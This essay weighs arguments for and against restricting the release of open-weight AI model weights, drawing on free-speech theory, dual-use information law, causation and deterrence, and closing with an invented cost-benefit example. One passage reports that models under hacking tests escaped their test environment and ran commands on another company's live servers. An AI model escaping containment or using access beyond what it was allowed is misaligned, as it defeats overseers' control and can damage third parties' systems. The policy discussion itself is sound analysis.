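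Bostrom put AI in a separate category, "artificial intelligence hazard", for threats that come mainly from a program's intelligence. He did not generally group these with the failures and misuses of information systems, because a human brain is also an information system and a category that broad would explain little. His scheme includes AI risks in the same way as risks from any dangerous technology, through the growth of knowledge that makes the technology possible.

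His idea hazard also shows a limit to what withholding weights can achieve. If a developer announces that its model has found a new way to attack encryption, rivals learn that such a method exists and that a model can find it, even if the developer withholds the weights.

### Library or padlock

Weights hold a great deal of the human writing in their training data. Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the opening "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and had it always choose the most likely next token. The model produced almost the whole first Harry Potter book, and most of the differences from the original were in formatting or American spelling. Lemley and Cooper insist that the model literally stores the text, although it doesn't organize its contents as a database does.

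Models vary enormously in how much they store. The former head of Stability AI boasted that his company had squeezed two billion images into a file of two to four gigabytes. That is at most about two bytes per image, so the file can't hold most of the pictures in any recognisable form. Courts have disagreed about whether models contain copies of the works they learned from. A court in Munich found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, while the High Court in London found that Stability AI's image model was not a copy of the photographs it had learned from. Lemley and Cooper expect copyright law to settle on a practical test, under which a model contains a work only if people can easily get the work out. The same test would be a good way to decide whether a model contains a fact.

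A broader version of the argument compares the whole model to a library. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) uses the name "bibliotechnism" for a view associated with the psychologist Alison Gopnik, that language models are cultural technologies for passing on what people have already learned. On this view, a model has no beliefs to express, and its words get their meaning from the human writing it was trained on. If this is right, restricting a model resembles closing a library.

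Researchers also study the weights themselves. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes the millions of published weights as a new kind of data that reflects both how networks learn and what they learned. The best case for calling weights information is that they contain human knowledge, scientists learn from them, and copying them, like copying a theorem, doesn't deprive the original holder of them.

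Rozenshtein, who asks whether American free speech law protects weights, replies that people mainly use them to make machines act. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) agree in *Securing the Weights* and add that nobody uses weights as a medium of human communication. Programmers have made the same point in a debate over what the Debian operating system should count as software. In *Back to basics*, jzb (2025), an editor at the news site LWN, wrote that models differ from audio files and PDFs because people use them to accomplish a task, such as turning speech into text.

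Scientists study weights to learn from them. Rozenshtein replies with an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr: the best way to teach someone how a new padlock works is to hand it over and let them take it apart. People can learn about any object this way, so the fact that they can learn from a thing doesn't show that it is information and not a tool. This is a good reply to the bare claim that researchers study weights, but it is weaker when the study teaches them about something else, such as how learning works in general. Scientific data, like weights, is often unreadable, and Rozenshtein concedes that the law may protect it. He answers that most people don't want weights for describing the world. That is true, but it gives no reason to treat the researchers like everyone else.

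The library comparison has a different weakness. Closing a library takes the books away, but withholding a model's weights may leave every answer available, since people can usually use the model through hosted access. Some people do lose out. If a provider blocks a lawful question, its users can't get round the block by running the model themselves, and people who can't send their data to a provider or have no internet connection can't use the model at all.

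Shevlane was right that a model is both information and a tool. Calling its weights one or the other doesn't settle whether they should be restricted.

### Which reasons for free information apply

The need to check other people's claims applies almost fully to model weights. If a developer says that its model treats men's and women's job applications alike, an outsider with the weights can test the claim repeatedly on a model that doesn't change, and can look inside the model for the cause of its behavior. Hosted access allows some of this, but the provider can alter the model or refuse the tests. A gated download for qualified researchers would meet much of the need, but would exclude outsiders whom no one had considered approving.

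The interest in receiving ideas applies to a model's answers and only indirectly to its weights. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Americans have a right to encounter ideas from any source and judge them for themselves. That is a strong reason for a government not to dictate what models may say about politics or history. It is also a reason not to restrict weights where hosted models are unavailable or heavily filtered, especially where the government chooses which models people may run in order to control the answers. It is a much weaker reason where people can get the same answers from a hosted model.

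Letting one more person copy a model's weights costs the developer nothing, which is a reason to share them. But computer viruses are also cheap to copy, and cheap copying spreads harm as easily as benefit.

There is less reason to fear that governments will suppress inconvenient truths by banning the release of model weights than by banning books. If a government banned the release of Ergo's weights, everyone would still be free to publish how Amazon built it, what it can do and every fact it has ever produced.

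Respect for a person's own judgement is the reason that carries over least to model weights. A pamphlet that urges violence does harm only if a reader weighs what it says and decides to act, and many people think a government should trust readers to judge for themselves. If someone has already decided to attack a hospital's computers and uses a model to do it, the model provides the skill but doesn't change his mind. Withholding the model therefore doesn't interfere with his judgement about what is true or what he ought to do.

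## Information that gives reasons and information that gives means

A pamphlet that persuades someone to commit an attack may do as much harm as a manual that explains how to carry it out. In *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that a government may count that harm as a reason to restrict the manual but not the pamphlet.

### Scanlon's argument

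Scanlon defined an act of expression as any act intended to convey a proposition or an attitude. This includes speeches and paintings, but also some terrorist bombings. No government has to tolerate all of these acts, and he saw no way to limit the definition to those that deserve protection without being arbitrary. So he asked which justifications a government may give for restricting expression, rather than which acts it may restrict.

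His answer starts from the claim that a government is legitimate only if citizens can accept its authority while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. An autonomous person, in Scanlon's sense, decides for herself what to believe and how to weigh the reasons for and against an action. Even someone who obeys a law only because she fears prison can be autonomous in this sense, as long as she makes up her own mind about whether the law is a good one.

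However, she cannot let the government keep arguments from her in case she believes the wrong ones, because she would then be relying on its judgement instead of her own. She also cannot let it silence people who urge her to break a law, because she needs to hear them to decide whether the law deserves obedience.

From this Scanlon derived what he called the Millian Principle, after John Stuart Mill, the Victorian defender of free discussion. Under the principle, two kinds of harm may not form part of the case for a legal restriction on expression:

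- the harm to people of coming to hold false beliefs because of what they heard or read;
- the harm that people do after hearing or reading something, if it contributed only by persuading them that the act was worth doing.

The government may still punish the act itself. Mill defended free discussion largely for its results, above all the discovery of truth. The teaching notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"* (2012) point out that this defence depends on the effects of suppression, and that security might sometimes outweigh the value of truth. Scanlon wanted a limit that would hold even when suppression would do more good than harm.

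The principle limits what governments may do, but it doesn't entitle anyone to information. Godfrey-Smith, in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*, quotes Scanlon's remark that it is "a long step" from the principle to a right to whatever information one needs for a decision. A programmer who wants a model's weights can't use the principle to demand them.

### Where the principle stops

Scanlon contrasted expression that moves people by pointing out what they take to be good reasons with expression that gives them "the means to do what they wanted to do anyway". He appealed to ordinary ideas about responsibility. If I persuade you to rob a bank, you still act on your own judgement. If you have already decided to rob it and I give you the combination of the safe, I help you much as a getaway driver would.

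Scanlon's main example was a misanthropic inventor who discovers how anyone could make nerve gas in a kitchen from ordinary ingredients. Scanlon thought the law could stop the inventor from handing out the recipe or broadcasting it on television, just as it could stop him from handing out cans of the gas. His reason was that the recipe gives people a means of gassing others but doesn't help them decide whether to do it.

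But a harm that may be counted does not always justify a restriction, because the principle only excludes certain justifications. The government still has to weigh the harm against the value of the expression, and Scanlon also required it to respect political rights and a fair distribution of access to the means of expression. The nerve-gas recipe is an easy case because the harm is enormous and the recipe has hardly any other use. If the same recipe also made a cheap medicine, the government would have to weigh the deaths against the benefit to patients. In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), the American law professor Eugene Volokh concludes that Scanlon's theory offers little argument for protecting information that helps criminals, and little for restricting it.

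### Why Scanlon gave up much of the theory

Within a decade Scanlon had abandoned most of the 1972 paper. According to Godfrey-Smith, he decided that the principle protected too much. A deceptive advertisement does harm by making people believe something false, which is the kind of harm the principle excludes, yet laws against it seem plainly justified. He had the same difficulty with the ban on television advertising for cigarettes, and the principle was also too permissive about libel. He came to think that autonomy was an unhelpful basis for free expression.

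Godfrey-Smith wants to keep the central idea without Scanlon's Kantian account of agency. On his version, expression deserves protection because making up one's own mind has a special status, and advertising can have stricter rules because buying and selling create different incentives. He finds it notable that Scanlon needed some "footwork" to exclude the nerve-gas recipe. But the exclusion follows from Scanlon's own reasoning, because his theory protects expression for the sake of people's freedom to judge, and the recipe does not affect their judgement.

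These objections do little to support the case against controls on releasing open-weight models. They show that governments may sometimes count the harm from persuasion, but they don't show that governments must ignore the harm from supplying means.

### A careless bank and a chemistry textbook

The MIT notes raise a harder case than the combination of a safe. Suppose someone tells a robber that a certain bank is lax about security. This gives him a reason to choose that bank, since the job will be easy, and it also helps him do the job.

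Scanlon's wording suggests a solution. His principle excludes a harm only if the words are connected to the deed "merely" by persuasion. The tip about the bank would help a robber who had already made up his mind, so the government may count at least that part of the harm. The principle therefore applies to each harm separately, and one leaflet can cause some harms that the government may count and others that it may not. If a leaflet contains a call to revolution and a recipe for explosives, a government may cite what people might do with the recipe but not how many readers the call might convert.

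The drawback of this solution is that the principle protects few facts. Almost any fact that makes a crime look attractive also makes it easier, including a newspaper's report that the police are on strike. The reason to protect the newspaper is instead that its report is valuable to people who aren't planning a crime.

The same is true of a chemistry textbook that explains how explosives work. Its publisher can be practically certain that, over the years, a few readers will misuse it. We normally blame people who knowingly help a criminal. Volokh points out that this rule suits someone who helps one criminal build one bomb, but not someone who sells chemicals or chemistry books to the public, knowing that they will help a few buyers commit crimes and many others do lawful work.

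### The bird-flu papers

In 2011, two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it very rarely spread between people. That December, the board that advises the US government on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the general findings without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

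The board was in effect trying to publish the reasons and withhold the means. Everyone would learn that H5N1 could become able to spread between mammals, which would give governments a reason to prepare. That knowledge might also encourage an attacker, as Bostrom's idea hazards do, but he would not learn which mutations to make.

But honest readers also wanted to know the mutations. A laboratory that tests infected poultry, for example, has to know which changes to look for. Officials hoped to give the full papers only to people with a legitimate need for them, but found no workable way to do it. In March 2012, after both teams had revised their papers, the board changed its mind and backed publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six. The journals had published both in full by the end of June.

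The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export. European rules require a licence to send certain dual-use technology abroad, and officials told him that this included submitting the paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. His institution then challenged the requirement. The rules exempt basic scientific research, but in 2013 a Dutch court held that the exemption did not apply because the work had a practical aim. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether such papers need a licence.

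Model developers often publish their findings and withhold the means, as the biosecurity board wanted the flu researchers to do. For example, a company may publish a report on its model's abilities but keep the weights private. Unlike the flu researchers, it can still give outsiders much of the practical benefit through hosted access.

### Volokh on dual-use information

Something is dual-use if it has both lawful and harmful uses that cannot easily be separated. Volokh compares dual-use information to guns, knives, alcohol and video recorders, whose sellers usually can't tell which buyers will misuse them. One option is to outlaw only the harmful use, but much of that happens out of sight, where police have trouble finding and deterring it. Distribution is easier to see and block, but banning it also stops the lawful uses. For ordinary products the law mostly compromises, for instance by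 restricting some versions of a product or some ways of selling it.

American courts have less room to compromise over speech, because the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, generally forbids officials to decide whose speech is worth more. Volokh gives examples of the speech they would have to judge. A description of a security flaw helps burglars, but it also helps customers see that a manufacturer has been negligent. Voters can't sensibly debate controls on a chemical without knowing how easily someone could turn it into a bomb. Even *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, sold about 13,000 copies, but a court knew of only one reader who had used it to kill. Volokh supposes that most of the others were curious or enjoyed the fantasy.

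He also rejects a test based on the publisher's intentions, partly because courts would often have to guess at them. Such a test would also miss many publishers. After a lawsuit took *Hit Man* off the market, people posted free copies online, and many of them apparently wanted only to oppose censorship.

Volokh would let the law restrict speech that substantially helps criminals in three situations.

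**The speaker gives the information to a few people, knowing they are likely to use it for a crime.** Volokh imagines a retired burglar who explains an alarm to an old friend while begging him not to commit the burglary. The burglar doesn't want the crime to happen, but the explanation has no other likely use. Volokh is quite confident about this exception.

**The information has almost no lawful uses, even if the speaker publishes it to everyone.** His examples are computer passwords and other people's social security numbers. He is less sure here, because courts might gradually stretch "very few" lawful uses to cover information that has many.

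**The information could lead to extraordinarily severe harm.** Volokh has in mind nuclear or biological weapons that could kill tens of thousands of people in one incident. He accepts that restricting such information would hamper honest research and might weaken defences more than it weakened attackers. In 2001, scientists published a method of making a mousepox virus that resists vaccination. Publishing it alerted governments to a danger and, as Volokh notes, also made the danger worse.

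He would not lower that last threshold to include ordinary murder. In his view, accepting a slightly higher risk of homicide is part of protecting free speech. Scanlon's principle and Volokh's exceptions apply to the examples so far roughly as follows.

| Information | May a government count the harm, on Scanlon's principle? | Would Volokh's exceptions allow a restriction? |
|---|---|---|
| A pamphlet urging people to break a law | No | No |
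| A tip to a robber about a careless bank | Yes, so far as it helps him do the job | Yes, if the speaker knows his plans |
| A list of other people's passwords | Yes | Yes, because it has almost no lawful uses |
| A chemistry textbook | Yes | No |
| The methods in the bird-flu papers | Yes | Perhaps, if they could lead to mass death |

### Teaching someone who plans a crime

In December 2025, the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld a law much like Volokh's exception for speech to likely criminals. The law makes it a crime to teach someone to make or use explosives while knowing that the student intends to use the lesson for a federal crime of violence. It restricts the spread of information based on the student's intended use.

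Christopher Arthur sold manuals and training in what he called wartime tactics. An FBI informant told Arthur that federal agents had been to the informant's house and would probably return, and that the informant wanted to be ready. Arthur spent three hours explaining how to defend the house with explosives. He received 25 years in prison for this and for weapons that agents found at his own home.

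In *United States v. Arthur*, Judge Agee (2025) reasoned that without Arthur's lesson in making explosives, the student would lack the means to commit his intended crime. If Arthur had handed over finished explosives, nobody would doubt that he had helped, and Agee saw no real difference between that and teaching the student to make them. Scanlon had made the same comparison between a recipe for nerve gas and a can of it.

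The ruling does not extend easily to publication. Agee gives the example of someone who sends a book on bomb-making to ten people and learns afterwards that one of them is planning an attack. The sender has not broken this law, because he didn't know of the plan when he sent the book. Agee also thinks the law's wording suggests that it covers teaching particular people. A companion provision covers information sent to the world at large, but only if the speaker intends someone to use it for a violent crime.

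Judge Gregory dissented, objecting that the law covers any information "pertaining to" explosives, even in part, and that courts had treated gasoline and methane as explosives. Prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge by showing that someone deliberately ignored warning signs. A physics lecturer who had received a threatening letter from someone in the audience might therefore cancel a lecture on combustion. Gregory argued that speakers know their own intentions but have to guess their listeners'. He added, in a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fourth Circuit (2-1) Upholds Ban on Teaching Any Person How to Make …*, that punishing someone for repeating public information doesn't stop the listener from finding it elsewhere. The lecturer example raises a fair concern about the law's wording, but Arthur's case was very different because his student told him what he was preparing for.

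Five weeks later, other judges of the same court decided the case of a man who had supplied reasons. Days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Ali Al-Timimi told a group of young men in Virginia that they had a religious duty to defend Afghanistan, and urged them to train with a militant group in Pakistan. Several went. A court sentenced him to life imprisonment in 2005. In *United States v. Al-Timimi*, Judge Wynn (2026) overturned his remaining convictions because Al-Timimi had encouraged crimes without giving anyone operational help to commit them. Even this case did not separate reasons from means perfectly, since Al-Timimi had also named a man who could put the others in touch with the group. Wynn considered this too general to count as help.

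American law does not fully follow Scanlon, because it allows punishment for persuasion when a speaker intends to cause an imminent crime and is likely to succeed, or deliberately urges someone to commit a particular crime. The two opinions are also in tension, because Wynn wrote that a speaker who helps a crime through speech must intend to bring it about, whereas Agee had accepted that knowing the listener's plans was enough.

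### Applying this to weights

Open weights give people the means to act. Someone who uses a private copy of Ergo to break into a company's network already wants to get in, so Scanlon's principle doesn't prevent a government from counting the break-in among the harms of the release.

The principle does rule out another argument for the same ban. A language model can also write political essays, and a government might want to stop a release because those essays could win people over to a cause it dislikes, but the principle doesn't allow it to count harm from persuasion. A government that wants to restrict weights therefore has to specify the harm it wants to prevent, and it shouldn't use a ban justified as a way to prevent attacks on hospitals to control what models argue.

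Weights are also dual-use to an extreme degree, since one large model covers so many subjects. Most of Volokh's exceptions therefore fail to reach a public release:

- **Likely criminals.** When Amazon uploaded Ergo, it did not know which downloaders would misuse it. On Agee's reasoning, a message from one of them after the upload would come too late to make the upload a crime under a similar law. The exception would reach an engineer who adapted a model for a gang whose plans he knew.
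- **Very few lawful uses.** Ergo has a vast number. Even a copy that never refuses a request is useful to people who test their own company's security. A small model trained only to write fake messages from banks might qualify.
- **Extraordinarily severe harm.** This exception could apply if a model gave substantial help with a weapon capable of killing tens of thousands of people.

The exception for extraordinary harm is difficult to apply to a general model. Volokh would let courts uphold a ban on explaining how to build nuclear or biological weapons without estimating how likely anyone is to use the explanation, because he thinks such estimates are too uncertain to be useful. This works for a weapon design because an expert can tell what it is for by reading it. Nobody can tell this from a file of weights, and almost any capable model might give a little help with causing extraordinary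 harm. Unless a government estimated how much help a model gives and how likely someone is to use that help, the exception could cover nearly every strong model.

A release outside these exceptions could still be illegal. Volokh proposed them as exceptions to the constitutional protection of speech, and he set aside whether that protection covers computer code. Legislatures go further with products. The United States bans most civilians from owning machine guns, even though people collect them and use them for target shooting, and Volokh thinks criminals seldom use them. Legislators judged that the danger outweighed the lawful uses. If weights are more like a product than like speech, a legislature could make the same kind of judgement about them, though it would have far more lawful uses to consider.

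## The argument that only harmful use should be restricted

Many technology companies, investors and commentators think governments should leave open-weight models alone and act only against people who misuse them. In full, their argument runs:

1. Weights harm no one until somebody uses them.
2. A person who freely chooses to misuse them is responsible for the harm.
3. The law can deter or stop such people.
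4. Controls on the spread of weights also burden the many people who would use them lawfully.
5. So governments should restrict only harmful use.

Most supporters rely on only some of these steps, and several of the best-known statements from 2026 stop short of the conclusion.

### Supporters and critics

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, gives the plainest version of this argument. Writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he points out that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer, but has no special rules for how manufacturers make hammers. He wants prosecutors to enforce existing fraud and civil rights laws against people who break them with AI. Rules on building models, he argues, would mainly hurt start-ups, because large companies can afford dozens of lawyers. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard had made much the same case in a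 passage quoted by Willison (2024). Both were criticizing rules on development, so part of their criticism would not apply to a law that let a company train any model but not upload the weights.

The dispute became urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Officials in Washington considered barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. In response, more than 200 companies and organisations, including Meta and Amazon, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered versions are hard to trace. They asked for protections tied to demonstrated harms, and for governments to avoid "premature restrictions". The word "premature" leaves room for later restrictions,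 so a company could sign the letter without accepting that only use should ever be restricted.

Stout (2026) comes closer to the full argument in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, an article for the law and economics site Truth on the Market. He opposes bans and export controls on weights and wants companies that sell hosted access to watch for abuse instead, because they can see new accounts, payments and patterns of queries long before a regulator can.

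Nvidia and Anthropic both published statements against blanket bans on 27 July. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Nvidia and its partners warned that such bans would weaken cyber defence and concentrate power in a few closed providers. They called for "clear rules against malicious misuse", but also for strong safeguards and rigorous evaluation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had defended Chinese open models a few days earlier. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) paraphrased his message as "Target the misconduct, not the models". The misconduct under discussion was mainly distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, and did not include crimes that downloaders might commit.

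Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he also asked for mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. He didn't say what should happen to a model that fails, but a mandatory test would achieve little if developers could ignore the result. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that both companies wanted regulators to focus on specific risks and misuse. That describes Nvidia's statement better than Anthropic's, because mandatory testing would let a government intervene before any misuse occurred.

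The ban that officials were considering would have been a use control, since it limited what American companies could do with files that anyone could download. Amodei objected that it would miss the danger, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The principle "restrict use, not spread" therefore doesn't rule out the proposal that started the dispute. To rule it out, the principle would have to be that only harmful use should be restricted.

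Other writers reject the conclusion outright. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Toh and Jain would keep the weights of the most capable systems off public download sites. They judge a system by its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record, and place it in the highest tier that any of these indicates, so a developer couldn't get a powerful model into the open tier by describing it as educational. Tech Policy Press published a simpler argument, that any good reason for a government to supervise the safety of closed models is also a reason to supervise open ones.

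Many of these parties have money at stake. Nvidia could gain from cheap open models because people need chips to run them, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026) noted. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that build on such models. Anthropic sells access to closed ones, and according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business. Both sides have commercial motives, so those motives don't help much in deciding who is right.

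### Harm comes only with use

Ergo does nothing while it sits on a disk. Neither does a vial of smallpox virus in a locked freezer, yet governments strictly limit who may hold one, because once someone has opened it, they may be too late to prevent an outbreak. Harm comes only with use, but it doesn't follow that this is when a government has the best chance of preventing it.

The provider of a hosted model can often wait for the first signs of misuse before acting, but with open weights the best chance to act may come before release. Hendrycks and colleagues describe published weights as "irreversibly proliferated", a phrase they also use for a published recipe for a biological weapon.

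Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, argues that we should treat AI as we treat people. Everyone is capable of crime, but we punish crimes instead of locking everyone up as a precaution. The comparison is weak because imprisonment takes away a person's liberty, whereas withholding a model's weights denies people a useful tool but otherwise leaves their lives as they were. Stoica also includes driving and practising medicine among his models for AI regulation, and both require a licence in advance.

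Stoica's better argument is that a general model may be used for tasks, in settings and with tools that nobody considered when testing it, including tools that didn't exist at the time. He therefore treats tests before release as a baseline and relies mainly on continuous checks of systems in real-world use, followed by quick repairs. This would work well for a hosted model, but not for a private copy. If tests can't predict what a model will do, that is a reason to be more cautious about releasing its weights.

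A model can also cause harm when no one is misusing it. In July 2026, as Stout recounts, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when they escaped the test environment and ran commands on Hugging Face's live servers. OpenAI's staff had a lawful purpose, and no one had chosen to break in. A hobbyist who gives an open-weight model control of a computer could cause a similar accident. A law against harmful use would therefore have to cover carelessness as well as malice, and the claim that misusers are responsible for what they freely choose wouldn't apply to such accidents.

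### Who is responsible for misuse

The idea that a free choice shifts responsibility has a long history in law and philosophy. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that courts and ordinary people usually trace a harm back no further than the last free, deliberate and informed act. If a man lends his neighbour an axe and the neighbour later murders someone with it, we say the neighbour caused the death. By this reasoning, criminals who use an open-weight model to do harm are the cause of that harm, even though the developer gave them the opportunity by releasing the weights.

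The rule has exceptions. In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole the owner's jewellery. The court made the decorator pay, even though the thief had acted freely, because theft was exactly what the decorator should have guarded against. Making him pay did not excuse the thief, since holding one person responsible for a harm need not make another less responsible.

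Philosophers call what the decorator did *enabling* harm. Philippa Foot, in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), used the word for removing an obstacle that is holding back a train of events. Many philosophers think enabling harm is easier to justify than doing it, but harder to justify than failing to prevent it. Releasing weights seems to be enabling in roughly this sense, since it removes the obstacle of a user's lack of skill. The developer has done more than fail to intervene, though it hasn't attacked anyone.

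Whether an enabler is to blame depends largely on what she knew. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, mentions in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es) that in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The bartender can see that the customer is drunk, but Amazon can't see who is downloading Ergo. Like the publisher of a chemistry textbook or a shopkeeper who sells kitchen knives, Amazon knows only that a few customers will probably do harm, and hardly anyone blames the shopkeeper for that harm.

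But we excuse the shopkeeper partly because knives are useful in every kitchen, a single knife can injure only so many people, and an attacker who couldn't buy one from her would get one elsewhere. If she sold something that was seldom useful and could kill a whole town, the same statistical knowledge would count heavily against her. So foreseeing that some stranger will do wrong isn't enough to make someone responsible for it, but it matters more when the likely harm is greater, the benefits are smaller, and the wrongdoer has fewer other ways to get what they need.

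Buytaert, who strongly supports open weights, thinks several parties can share responsibility for one incident because each had a different chance to prevent the harm. In his view, the model's developer is responsible for training and release, a company that builds a product with the model is responsible for what it lets the model do, and a user is responsible for deliberate misuse.

Even if the misuser alone is to blame, a government might still be justified in restricting release, because laws often limit innocent people to protect others. American pharmacies keep cold remedies containing pseudoephedrine behind the counter and record who buys them, because a few buyers turn the drug into methamphetamine. Nobody thinks pharmacists or people with blocked noses are responsible for the drug trade, but they put up with the inconvenience because it makes a serious crime harder.

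It is unfair to burden people because of crimes they had no part in, and this counts against every control on spread. The unfairness is greater when the burden is heavy or the protection slight. Someone who thinks this unfairness always outweighs the protection would also have to oppose the rule on cold remedies.

### Misusers the law cannot deter

The threat of punishment works best on people who have something to lose and expect to be caught. Suppose a fraudster expects to gain $10,000 and dreads a conviction as much as losing $200,000. If the chance of conviction is 10%, his expected penalty is equivalent to losing $20,000, so he would do better to stay honest. If using a private copy of a model leaves no records with a provider and the chance falls to 2%, the expected penalty drops to $4,000 and the fraud is worth the risk to him.

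The government can respond by improving law enforcement, and Perault wants it to give prosecutors technical training and help agencies share information. These measures are sensible against ordinary crime. A fraudster has to collect money somehow and a stalker usually knows his victim, so both leave evidence unrelated to the model. For crimes like these, the claim that the law can deter or stop misusers is at least partly right.

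The argument is much less convincing for three kinds of attackers. Anonymous attackers may never become suspects. Foreign attackers may be identified but live in a country that refuses to extradite them, or work for its government. Attackers willing to die have little to fear from prison. In 1995, the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. Japan caught and eventually executed the group's leaders, but the prospect of such punishment had not stopped them.

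Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on a similar difference. They think major powers can deter one another by threatening sabotage, but they want to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists altogether. They argue that publishing the weights of a model able to help build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing those weights to a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely to make biological weapons.

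Restricting only harmful use also works less well when the harm could be very large. The economist Steven Shavell compared making people pay for harm afterwards with imposing safety rules beforehand in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Payment afterwards works badly when the person responsible can't cover the loss or is likely to escape a lawsuit. A student who starts an epidemic can't compensate the victims, even if a court takes everything he owns. Criminal law has the same limit, since it can't punish someone who kills a million people much more severely than someone who kills one. Shavell also saw advantages in payment afterwards, because people often know the risks of their own activities better than a regulator does, and courts have to act only when something has gone wrong. Those reasons apply well to a company that uses Ergo to screen job applicants.

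Use controls can also stop people without threatening them, for example by blocking their requests. Stout means this kind of control when he writes "Police the API, Not the Model". His main example is distillation, where a rival copies a hosted model by sending it huge numbers of questions, and the host is well placed to act. But a criminal running a private copy of Kimi doesn't use anyone's API. Hosts also miss a good deal of misuse. Stout reports Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

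### What lawful users would lose

Nearly everyone who downloads a model means no harm, and critics of open release generally admit that it does a lot of good. Toh and Jain list private use, reproducible research, independent auditing and better service for neglected languages among its benefits, so they would let anyone download the weights of the least capable models, and perhaps those of some research models.

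When Hugging Face investigated an intrusion in the summer of 2026, closed AI tools blocked some of its work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. According to Nvidia, Hugging Face ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, and contained the attack. A model that required approval to download could have worked just as well, but only if Hugging Face had obtained approval before the emergency. CEPA, a policy institute, warns that official scrutiny can delay the models defenders need.

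The letter's signatories conclude that wide access helps defenders. Amodei replies that this depends on the field. He fears that a capable enough model could let someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Software companies, by contrast, can often release a fix overnight. So the Hugging Face case is good evidence about computer security but not much evidence about biology.

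**Privacy and independence from states.** Alex Gladstein's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes a dissident planning a protest. If she asks a hosted model for help, the provider can read her questions and her government may demand them. If she runs a model on her own machine, there is no company for the government to ask. Hosted services also usually require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes many people who live under dictatorships. Gladstein has spent two years helping the Human Rights Foundation train activists, who have used AI to make online museums about political prisoners and ways to communicate when the internet is down.

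This is probably the strongest reason to worry about spread controls, because the dissident can't rely on a government to approve her as a user. It best supports releasing models that run on a good laptop, which are seldom the ones that worry the critics most. Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants that activists need. The largest models need expensive machines, which most activists would have to rent, and the owner of a rented machine may receive the same government demand. The dissident's government can also download the model and use it for surveillance.

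**Competition and independence from providers.** A business that builds its products on one company's hosted model has to accept that company's prices and changes to the model. Open weights let the business move to another host or run the model itself. The July letter adds that businesses can use small, cheap models for routine tasks and save the expensive ones for hard problems. People who never download a model also benefit, because a free rival limits what every provider can charge. Huang also argues for variety on security grounds, because if everyone depends on one model, a single successful attack can affect them all.

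Restricting one release would not remove all these benefits. If a government had stopped Amazon from uploading Ergo, programmers would still have had Kimi and dozens of weaker models. They would have lost only Ergo's advantage over the next best model they could get. A ban on all strong open-weight models would remove far more of the benefits, because people who need to run a strong model privately would have none available.

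### A worked example

The argument's premises are that weights harm no one until they are used, that misusers are to blame for the harm, that the law stops most misusers, and that controls on spread burden everyone else. Even if all of these are true, it doesn't follow that only use should be restricted, because the few misusers the law doesn't stop might do more harm than lawful users would lose under controls on spread. The argument also needs the empirical premise that the harm left over by use controls is smaller than the burden of controlling spread.

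The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a million people would download a certain model and that 1 in 100,000 of them, or ten people, would try to misuse it. Controls on use stop 80% of those ten, which leaves two. Each has a 1% chance of success, so there will be 0.02 successes on average, or one for every fifty such releases.

Now suppose the government blocks the release and 90% of the misusers would find a substitute, another model that serves them about as well. Blocking the release then makes a difference only for the other 10%, and averts 0.002 successes. In general:

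harm averted = downloaders × share who would misuse × share not stopped × chance of success × share without a substitute × loss per success

The spread control averts $20,000 of harm if each success costs its victims $10 million, as a serious fraud might, and $200 million of harm if each success costs $100 billion, as an epidemic might.

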